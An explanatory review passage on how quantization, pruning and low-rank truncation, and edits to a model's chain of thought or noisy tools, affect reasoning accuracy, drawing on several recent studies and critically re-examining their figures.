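| The model is undecided | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

The same shift hardly matters in the first case but reverses the model's preference in the second. If the model then writes "wait", it will probably start another round of checking, with more undecided points where it could branch off again.

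To measure these shifts, the researchers gave the original and the quantized copy exactly the same text and compared their predictions for the next token. If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $v$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was largest where the original model was most uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" had some of the highest average divergences, and mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. Hesitation words were also two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain points as elsewhere.

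This explains why quantization changes a model's choice of such words, but not why it makes them more frequent. A random shift at an undecided point could just as easily turn "wait" into "so" as the reverse. Yet the 3-bit AWQ copy used more of them. The most affected tokens appeared 1.15 times as often as the least affected ones in its reasoning, compared with 0.57 times in the original's. Lotfi and colleagues describe their account as an intuition about one type of failure, not a complete causal explanation.

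They tested it by subtracting a fixed penalty, at every step, from the logits of 50 words that signal hesitation, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "reconsider". In the undecided case above, a penalty of 1 would lower the chance of "wait" from 62% back to 38%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six quantized versions and five benchmarks, penalties of different strengths shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% while accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. In the heavily quantized versions of all five models, with the best strength for each, reasoning became 4.1% to 28.0% shorter.

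On MATH-500, the penalty cut the AWQ copy's overthinking errors from 139 to 58. Its total errors fell by less, from 265 to 194, because other mistakes became slightly more common. Penalizing 50 random tokens instead had almost no effect, and penalizing the tokens that quantization affected least made the reasoning up to 41% longer.

Some of this benefit is unrelated to compression, because the penalty also shortened the reasoning of the uncompressed models by 5.6% to 10.0% and raised their average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Those gains may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the best penalty for each model after seeing the results. Expressions of doubt can help a model catch a mistake, so a penalty that works on these benchmarks could do harm elsewhere.

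### Pruned models that don't stop

Pruning can produce a similar failure, in which the model never gives an answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models and tested them on difficult MATH-500 problems that the unpruned models had solved. Each run could use up to 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Weights pruned | Correct | Did not finish | Finished with a wrong answer |
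|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |

Nearly all of the extra failures at 60% came from runs that didn't finish. Among the runs that did, the 7B model's accuracy only fell from 95.3% to 93.5%. The problems it didn't finish were probably harder than the rest, so the small drop doesn't prove that its reasoning was almost intact.

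Letting the models write longer answers helped little. On the 2025 AIME, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished runs by the 7B model with half its weights pruned from 42.5% to 12.5%, but its accuracy barely changed. Across all the settings tested, the longer limit produced at most three additional correct answers.

At 60% pruning, about 40% of the unfinished runs on MATH-500 had already stated the correct answer as a conclusion, typically after about 2,000 tokens. Stopping every run at its first conclusion would not recover all of these answers, though. The researchers knew which answer was right, but a model that had written several different conclusions would have to choose between them without that knowledge.

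The pruned models could still identify a good place to stop reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned copy finished reasoning written by the original and measured how likely the copy was to produce the end-of-reasoning marker where the original had stopped. On AIME problems, the 7B copy gave the marker a probability of 99.8% at 50% pruning and 95.7% at 60%, but only 3.6% at 70%.

So up to 60% pruning, the trouble mostly arises when the model has to continue from its own text. The researchers took the original model's reasoning up to a point just after it reached the answer, then let each model carry on from there. They counted a paragraph as repetitive if it closely resembled an earlier one. The original 7B model followed a new paragraph with a repetitive one 2.6% of the time, and a repetitive paragraph with another repetitive one 2.9% of the time. At 60% pruning, these rates rose to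 6.4% and 32.7%, so the pruned model was somewhat more likely to start repeating itself and much more likely to keep doing so.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared continuations that stopped with continuations of the same text that didn't. They took the average difference in the models' activations as a direction and added it to a running model's activations to push it towards stopping. They report that this improved accuracy and the rate of finishing across six models, without retraining. The result supports the expectation that a learned procedure can survive moderate damage, because a push in one fixed direction can't supply the solution to a particular problem.

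### Meeting every requirement and trying again

Compression also affects whether a model can satisfy several requirements at once. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and their compressed copies on a range of abilities. One test, IFEval, gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It measures how many individual instructions a model follows and for how many prompts it follows every instruction. The pruned copies here use the 2:4 pattern.

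| Model | Version | Single instructions followed | Prompts with all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 82.4% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned (2:4) | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pruned (2:4) | 58.6% | 45.5% |

The pruned Llama kept 64% of its score on single instructions but only 53% on whole prompts. In most of the models, 4-bit quantization changed both scores much less. Ning and colleagues conclude that compression tends to impair a model's ability to coordinate instructions before its ability to recognize each one.

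The compounding formula from the puzzle studies gives a simpler explanation. A model that follows each instruction with probability $q$ follows all $k$ instructions in a prompt with probability $q^k$. The original Llama's two scores fit this formula when $k$ is about 1.5. With the same $k$, the formula predicts that the pruned copy will satisfy 38% of prompts, close to the actual 39.4%. For Qwen it predicts 47%, compared with an actual 45.5%. Whole-prompt scores fall more because each prompt gives the model more chances to fail, so these scores don't show any separate loss of coordination. A user who needs every requirement met is still affected by the larger drop in whole-prompt scores.

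A pruned model whose first program is wrong may still produce a correct one on a later attempt. Ning and colleagues measured this by sampling 100 programs for each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Model | Version | Success rate of a single attempt | Problems solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Half pruned, any position | 49.3% | 76.2% |
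| Qwen2.5-7B | Half pruned, 2:4 | 17.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 63.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half pruned, any position | 37.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half pruned, 2:4 | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The Qwen copy with weights removed at any position kept 70% of the original's single-attempt score and 89% of its score over 100 attempts. Pruning had made many correct programs less likely, but the copy could still produce them. The 2:4 copy of Llama gained little from repeated attempts, which suggests that it had lost more than reliability. Repeated attempts help only if someone can identify the correct program, for example by running tests.

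The HumanEval results for quantized models are less trustworthy. Several pairs of versions, including the 4-bit and 8-bit GPTQ copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, have identical scores to four decimal places. That is very unlikely when each score comes from thousands of random samples.

Scores can also change because a model presents its answer differently. Ning and colleagues marked GSM8K answers in two ways: strict marking required the number to follow a set phrase, while flexible marking looked for it elsewhere in the text. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 33.5% to 16.9% under strict marking, but only from 76.0% to 72.3% under flexible marking. Pruning half its weights, with no restriction on their position, raised its strict score to 43.7% and lowered its flexible score to 70.4%. A tester using only the strict score would conclude that quantization had halved the model's arithmetic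 ability and that pruning had improved it.

### Steps from outside the procedure

A model that carries out instructions at work might add steps that don't belong. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, looked for this failure in compressed models that had passed the usual checks. One check requires perplexity to be at most 1.15 times the original's. Another compares accuracy on MMLU. The last feeds random numbers into the original and compressed layers and compares the outputs.

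The researchers wrote artificial procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depends on a condition. The prompt contained the procedure the model was meant to use and a second one as a distractor. The model had to list the exact steps in order, once for a system in maintenance mode and once for a system that wasn't. The researchers counted the listed steps that appeared in their collection of procedures but not in the correct one.

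The study mainly compared low-rank truncation with pruning. It used pruned copies with a similar rise in perplexity to try to separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of damage. For Mistral and Llama, it used 24 procedures, two wordings and three random seeds, giving 144 comparisons per copy. For Qwen, it used only 12 procedures.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query (95% interval) |
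|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mild truncation | 1.069 | +1.729 (1.076 to 2.424) |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger truncation | 1.201 | +2.931 (2.153 to 3.750) |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.146 (−0.375 to 0.035) |
| Qwen3-8B | Truncation | 1.17 | +0.208 (0.042 to 0.375) |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.000 (0 to 0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mild truncation | 1.089 | +0.056 (0.000 to 0.167) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger truncation | 1.290 | +1.285 (0.743 to 1.882) |
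| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.069 (0.021 to 0.125) |

On Mistral-7B, mild truncation added 1.729 wrong steps per query, while pruning caused no detectable rise. Kennedy and Kennedy call the two copies matched in perplexity, but the ratios are 1.069 for the truncated copy and 1.176 for the pruned one. The mismatch strengthens their point, since the pruned copy predicted text less well and still showed no detectable rise in wrong steps. The stronger truncation, with a ratio of 1.201, is a closer match for the pruned copy, and it did even worse than the mild one.

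The claim that bad copies pass the perplexity check is based on this one model. The paper marks the truncated Qwen copy as within the limit of 1.15, although its ratio is 1.17. The only truncated Llama copy within the limit showed no clear increase in wrong steps. Llama's pruned copy showed a small increase, with an interval that excludes zero, so pruning isn't entirely harmless by this measure.

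"Invented" is also a loose description of what the test counts. A step copied from the distractor counts as invented even though it is in the prompt, while a completely new step counts only if its wording matches one in the collection. Some of the failures may therefore be confusion between two procedures, though mixing up instructions can do as much damage as making up a step. The models only listed the steps, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would act on a wrong one.

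Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failures to the structure of the compression error, the difference between the original and compressed weights. They calculate how much of the squared error lies in each matrix's eight largest patterns, the kind that low-rank truncation uses. They also measure the size of the total error relative to the weights. Their proposed screen rejects a compressed copy if the share in those eight patterns exceeds 0.7% and the relative error exceeds 1%.

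This rule correctly sorted all six Mistral and Llama copies in the table, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds to fit those six. The gap between the groups is also narrow, with the eight largest patterns holding 0.79% to 0.90% of the error in the truncated copies and 0.54% to 0.60% in the pruned ones. A quantized copy with a large enough error also added steps, so the problem isn't unique to truncation. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Kennedy and Kennedy present the thresholds as illustrative. A company would learn more by running a procedure test on the copy it plans to use.

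### Better perplexity and worse arithmetic

Perplexity can improve while a model gets worse at a task. In *CompressionBench*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to compress language models to fit a storage limit. The agents could check perplexity as they worked. The researchers calculated it on text written by the original model, so it directly measured how well a compressed copy preserved the original's predictions.

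In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 compressed the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 to 8 gibibytes, less than a sixth of its size at 16 bits. Over successive versions, Claude reduced the rise in perplexity from 6.17% to 4.64%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72% across the versions trained by distillation, although scores on HumanEval and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved. Claude had tested the model's written answers earlier but did not repeat that test on the last versions.

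Each benchmark had only 50 questions, so some of the fall on GSM8K, from 44 correct answers to 36, could be chance. The researchers also limited each GSM8K answer to 320 tokens. If compression made the solutions longer, as in the studies of token inflation, the model might have run out of tokens before giving a final answer it could otherwise have reached.

A more convincing comparison, between finished copies of the same model, uses all 150 questions. The original model had a perplexity of 3.22 and answered 111 questions correctly. A GPTQ copy had a perplexity of 3.55 and answered 69 correctly. A smaller copy, which other researchers made with a different method, had a worse perplexity of 3.76 but answered 98 correctly.

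High perplexity was still a sign of severe damage. All three copies of this model with a perplexity above 6 scored below 25%. An engineer can quickly reject a copy with very high perplexity, but low perplexity is not enough to approve one.

### The weights that reasoning depends on

If a few weights matter much more for reasoning than the rest, engineers could protect them. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* describes a way to find them. The researchers had GPT-4o mark passages in 120 model outputs where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. For each weight matrix, they averaged the activations it produced during one of these behaviours and subtracted the average over all text. They rescaled the difference to get a direction $u$ associated with the behaviour.

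They then estimated how much a small push along that direction would affect the model's ability to predict the marked passages. If $a$ is the matrix's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on a passage, the importance score is approximately

$$I=\left|\operatorname{average}\left(u^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right)\right|.$$

The derivative gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation, so the researchers can score every matrix without altering each one separately. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the final layer's up projection had the highest score. This matrix expands the list of activations before another matrix shrinks it.

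*When Reasoning Meets Compression* checks the ranking by rounding a single matrix to 3 bits and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It averages the results across AIME 2024, the FOLIO logic test and Temporal Sequences.

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Importance rank | AIME 2024 | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2% | 65.2% |
| Final-layer up projection | Highest in the model | 20.0% | 48.9% |
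| Final-layer gate projection | Second in its layer | 33.3% | 54.2% |
| Final-layer value matrix | Last in its layer | 43.3% | 63.6% |
| Second-to-last layer's up projection | Second among up projections | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| First-layer up projection | Last among up projections | 6.7% | 50.5% |

Rounding the top-ranked matrix, which holds only 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered benchmark results by 16.3 points on average. But rounding the first layer's up projection, which ranked lowest of its type, did nearly as much damage on average and more on AIME. Errors in the first layer pass through every later one, and a ranking based on tiny changes may miss damage that builds up across layers. The small loss from rounding the value matrix also supports the ranking less than it seems to, because in this model that matrix has only a fourteenth as many weights as an up projection.

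The researchers also tried protecting important weights from compression. Compressing the whole model to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its average to 46.0%. When they restored the final layer's feed-forward matrices, about 2% of all weights, to 16 bits, the average rose 6.57 points to 52.57%. This recovered about a third of the loss for very little extra memory. The result doesn't show that these are the best weights to protect. Restoring a different 2% might also help, and the first-layer result makes the first layer an obvious candidate.

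## Disturbing a model while it reasons

Compression changes so many weights at once that researchers can rarely trace a wrong answer to any one of them. They can test a more specific cause if they leave the weights alone and change one thing in the middle of a run. In the simplest design, the tester stops a model partway through a problem, makes two copies of its reasoning so far, and alters one line in one copy. The model then continues from each copy several times, because it samples its tokens at random. If it reaches the right answer in 95% of continuations from the unaltered copy and 80% from the altered one, the change lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

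### Seven changes at five points

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed nine openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's chain of thought at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and discarded the rest. The same model then continued eight times from that point. On the mathematics problems alone, this produced 168,000 continuations per model.

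The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer in mathematics when the change came at the 10% point. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, wrote the text for most of the changes.

| Change | Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Distilled Qwen, 14B | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | 85.1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | 79.1% | 81.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
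| Random characters mixed into the last step | 80.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | 73.0% | 98.0% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Wrong next step | 81.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Invented mathematical "fact" | 82.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain of thought | 82.5% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 48.7% |

The paper describes these figures only as robustness metrics. A value such as 99.6% can't be a share of 600 problems, so the figures appear to be shares of the 4,800 continuations for each combination of model and change.

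Most models usually recovered, and the smallest recovered least often. Early changes generally did more harm than late ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 81.6% of the time after a wrong step at the 10% point and 93.3% of the time after one at the 90% point. By the later point, the model has most of a correct solution to work from, and perhaps the answer itself. For QwQ-32B, however, a Wikipedia paragraph did more harm near the end, where it lowered accuracy to 76.5%, than near the start, where it lowered accuracy to 84.7%.

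von Recum and colleagues argue that any errors must come from the changes, since every model had already solved every problem. But a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt without any disturbance. A better control would be to cut the chain at the same point, change nothing, and continue eight times. The closest substitute in their data is the correct step by another model. Compared with that, a wrong step cost the smallest model 3.5 points and the 14-billion-parameter model 0.2. Most of the small model's failures after a wrong step would therefore probably have happened anyway.

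Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been correct. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find a two-digit number $N$ such that writing a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times $N$. The supposedly wrong step is that $500 + N$ is 12 less than $9N$, which is correct and leads to the answer, 64. The researchers describe checking that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but they don't describe checking that the wrong steps were wrong. If many were harmless, the models would seem better at recovering from errors than they were.

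Repeated errors did less damage than the compounding formula from the puzzle studies would predict. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 94.2% of the time after one wrong step and 84.9% after five. If each step had independently carried the same risk, the second figure would have been about 74%. QwQ-32B fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%. Failures seem to be concentrated on certain problems, so a model that answers a problem correctly after one wrong step will probably still do so after another.

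The researchers also had one model continue another's disturbed reasoning. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it succeeded on 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own reasoning. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model started it.

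### How the measure decides the result

These last two figures, like most of the paper's main results, use majority robustness. A model is majority-robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations are right. The paper also reports two other measures, one requiring all eight to be right and the other requiring at least one.

If each continuation independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a majority is

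$$P(\text{at least 5 of 8})=\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}.$$

The chance that all eight succeed is $p^8$, and the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^8$.

| Success rate of one continuation | At least one of eight | Majority of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 100% | about 100% | 92.3% |
| 90% | about 100% | 99.5% | 43.0% |
| 80% | about 100% | 94.4% | 16.8% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
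| 60% | 99.9% | 59.4% | 1.7% |

A model that fails one continuation in ten scores 99.5% on majority robustness and 43.0% on all-run robustness. Von Recum and colleagues prefer the majority measure because it is less sensitive to unlucky samples, but it hides occasional failures for the same reason. Someone who runs this model once has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, despite its almost perfect majority score.

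The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on every problem. If a model always fails on one problem in ten and always succeeds on the rest, all three measures give 90%. A wide gap between the measures therefore suggests that the model is inconsistent between runs, and a narrow gap suggests that there are particular problems it cannot recover on. Publishing the success rate of single continuations along with all three measures would let readers tell these cases apart.

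### Doubt and faithful paraphrases

When models recover, they often begin by questioning the altered text. After a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, for example, one model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. To measure how common this was, the researchers had a language model classify whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

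Doubt was only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly, which is weak evidence that it causes recovery. Adding the word "Wait" right after the change tested this more directly. On the logic problems, it raised majority robustness by an average of 20.5 points across the models when the change was an unrelated opening at the 10% point, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step. The prompt to doubt helped most with a disturbance that some models had followed without expressing doubt. More doubt isn't always better, since suppressing words such as "wait" could help quantized models.

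Paraphrasing instead lowered the share of doubtful sentences, to 6.8% in the rewritten text and 7.6% in the continuation. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. At the 10% point, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model was right 81.3% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 99.0% after another model's correct step.

Mistakes in the paraphrases can explain only part of this gap of nearly 18 points. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated 93% of a sample of mathematical paraphrases as equivalent to the originals. Even if every flawed paraphrase led to a wrong answer, that would account for about 7 points.

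von Recum and colleagues infer that the paraphrase removes the doubt that models need to correct themselves, so they stop too soon. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model's chains did become 62% shorter, but QwQ-32B's became 44% shorter and it still answered correctly 99% of the time. Shorter reasoning was therefore not enough to cause the harm. Training might explain the difference, because all five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, lost almost none. Distilled models learned by imitating text, and perhaps an assertive style leads them to imitate a different kind of solution. The study didn't test this explanation.

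Even when models recover, they can reason for much longer. A Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the reasoning chain in six of the nine models and increased it by 665% in the smallest. Wrong steps added only 9% to 32% in every model except Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. That model's chains grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so its figures probably reflect something other than recovery.

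### Studies that found weaker recovery

Reasoning models can lose up to 92% of their original accuracy when unhelpful text replaces the start of their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed prewritten text at the beginning of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. The text was either uninformative rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, or an incorrect solution to the right question. They mainly tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, science and programming.

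When the researchers asked whether a passage addressed the given question, the large models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly. Yet they often followed such passages that appeared in their own reasoning. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers found similar trends in two other model families, so larger models don't always recover better from irrelevant text.

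The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after these short irrelevant passages. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it re-examined its work at least once, but it was checking the solution to the wrong question. This qualifies the idea that doubt supports recovery, because doubt about a calculation doesn't help if the model never looks back at the question.

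Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect passages and after full passages on an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their undisturbed accuracy. Many of these passages ended with a final answer, so a model could finish just by repeating that answer.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with 100 problems for each type of disturbance. Each model continued the published solution from its first steps, once with those steps intact and once with them altered, so every disturbed run had an undisturbed one to compare it with. The table shows some of the scores when one equation had a false result.

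| Model | Correct partial solution | One false result | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | −1 |

In one problem, the altered solution contained the false line 42 + 14 = 54, and the next step was to halve the total. GPT-4o-mini continued coherently from the false line, halving 54 to get 27 instead of the correct 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the false result a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large also recalculated it, without identifying the mistake.

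Other changes did less damage. Unnecessary extra information lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, and a false claim about what the problem's author believed lowered it by 2.8. Changing units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered it by 8.6. That figure is hard to interpret because some questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct quantity. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fit lines relating robustness to model size, but they had to guess the sizes of several closed models.

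A low score after a disturbance can also mean that the problem was already too hard for the model. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B on 100 competition problems, each with a flawed first step written by GPT-4o-mini. The model solved 20% of them, but it solved only 31% without the flawed step, so most of the problems were already too hard for it under these test conditions.

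Amjith and colleagues then trained versions of the model by reinforcement learning, with and without flawed first steps in the training problems. Ordinary training raised accuracy on clean problems to 41% but left it at 19% on disturbed ones. Training on a mixture of flawed and clean starts also gave 41% on clean problems, and 24% on disturbed ones. That five-point advantage is about as large as its statistical uncertainty. The model trained on the mixture kept 59% of its clean accuracy on disturbed problems, compared with 65% for the untrained model, so these results don't establish that the training improved recovery.

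The four studies disagree less once their designs are compared.

| Study | Text the model continued from | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Its own correct reasoning, usually with one changed step | All solved beforehand by every model | Most models usually recovered |
| Yang and colleagues | Unhelpful text from the very beginning | Benchmark questions, solved or unsolved | Up to 92% of accuracy lost |
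| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Someone else's solution with a false result | Easy for nearly every model | Up to 58 points lost by small models and 8 by large ones |
| Amjith and colleagues | A flawed first step by another model | Mostly too hard for the model | Accuracy fell from 31% to 20% |

A model recovers more easily when it has its own correct work to return to. When the disturbance comes first, the model has only the question to check it against. The studies agree where their designs are most similar. EXAONE-Deep-32B answered correctly only 48.7% of the time after an unrelated opening near the start of its reasoning, and Yang and colleagues also found the EXAONE models vulnerable to short irrelevant openings. A claim that reasoning models recover from errors therefore needs to specify the kind of error, how early it comes and how hard the problem is.

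### Noisy users and tools

In ordinary use, disturbances more often come from a confusing user or a faulty tool than from someone editing the model's reasoning. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models as agents that act through tools over many steps. Noisy users gave vague or contradictory instructions, changed the subject or added irrelevant details. Noisy tools failed, returned incomplete or false data, or buried the useful result in other text.

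A language model generated the noise from a prompt that the researchers had optimised to disrupt a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3. They required every task to remain solvable and used the same prompt for all the models. Because the noise was designed to be difficult, the scores don't measure how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

The table gives results on τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Several models can run with or without a reasoning mode.

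| Model | No noise | Noisy users | Noisy tools | Retention with noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 81% | 72% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, no reasoning | 71% | 64% | 48% | 68% |
| o3, reasoning | 70% | 68% | 57% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 58% | 50% | 31% | 53% |
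| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 56% | 50% | 31% | 55% |

Qwen3-Max had the highest score without noise, 17 points above o3, but the two scored about the same with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not strongly correlated. However, six of the eight models that ran both with and without reasoning retained more of their τ²-Bench score with noisy tools when reasoning was on. The gains ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and the smaller ones could be due to chance.

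Noisy tools harmed models more than noisy users did on τ²-Bench, but the two harmed many models about equally on VitaBench, the other interactive benchmark. An agent can ask a vague user to explain but may have no way to check a false tool result.

A correct outcome can also hide incoherent behaviour along the way, so the researchers propose a stricter score. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the agent's $i$-th step is valid and 0 if noise has led it astray, and let $c$ be 1 if the final outcome is correct. For a run of $T$ steps, the score is

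$$c\prod_{i=1}^{T}v_i.$$

A single invalid step reduces the score to zero. This rule excludes lucky successes, but it gives no credit to an agent that acts on a false search result, notices the mistake and corrects it. Many disturbance studies are designed to measure this kind of recovery, so a tester would need to record it separately.

### Deleting layers and adding noise inside the network

A tester can leave the text alone and disturb the calculations that produce it. Transformers tolerate this better than one might expect because each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it. If $h_l$ is the list that enters layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes from it, then

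$$h_{l+1}=h_l+f_l(h_l).$$

Deleting the layer removes only the second term. The next layer still receives everything that earlier layers contributed, although its input differs slightly from what it received in training.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in ordinary language models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did more harm than changes to the middle ones. Lad and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine tokens into larger units, the middle ones gradually build up features and candidate predictions, and the last ones settle on an output. If neighbouring middle layers make similar small improvements, losing one or reversing their order would do little harm.

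This redundancy doesn't guarantee that the model can still reason at length after the deletion. Like perplexity, the test measures predictions on existing text, so it doesn't show how errors would compound in a long chain of thought. The model would need to detect and correct those errors, and the deletion might also have weakened its ability to do so.

The distilled Llama model with fewer layers lost far more reasoning ability than knowledge. This gives some reason for concern, although the model's further training could also have affected the result. A cleaner experiment would delete one layer from a reasoning model, let it write complete solutions and measure how often it recovers from an altered step.

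Random noise in the weights often does less harm than its total size suggests, because many small errors cancel out. Suppose each of the 4,096 inputs to a calculation contributes an error of typical size $e$. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to $4{,}096e$. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically only $\sqrt{4{,}096}\,e=64e$. This may help explain why models tolerate the scattered errors of rounding, and why Kennedy and Kennedy saw more harm from low-rank truncation, whose errors are concentrated in a few large patterns. A test that adds only random noise could therefore overstate how well a network would withstand a structured error of the same size.

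Changing a reasoning model's activations can also redirect it without destroying its ability to solve problems. When Nguyen and colleagues pushed pruned models' activations towards stopping, more runs finished and accuracy improved. The models tolerated this change throughout long chains of thought, but the researchers had chosen its direction to be helpful. A random push of the same size would test tolerance better.

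The effect of noise also depends on whether it stays fixed or is redrawn each time. In an ordinary model, either kind passes through a series of different layers, so it is hard to see how a repeated error builds up. The two kinds of noise are easier to compare in models that apply the same block of layers many times.

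## Repeated runs of long tasks and reports from deployed agents

An undisturbed language model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Researchers can run an unaltered model many times on each task to distinguish the tasks it can't do from those it does unreliably.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 60% of their runs. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, while agent B solves every task three times out of five. To distinguish such agents, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds a second score, the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run, which is similar to the all-run measure for disturbed reasoning. This score would be 60% for agent A and 0% for agent B.

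Agents commonly succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tool-using tasks three times each. Of the 2,376 pairs of a model and a task, 515 (22%) had both successes and failures. The share of pairs that could go either way is probably higher, because even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of three successes in a row. Ability and difficulty can't explain the mixed results, since both are fixed within a pair. The paper attributes the failures to agents straying from a set of tools that successful runs tend to share. But an agent may also use unusual tools to repair an earlier mistake, so the straying could be a result of the failure.

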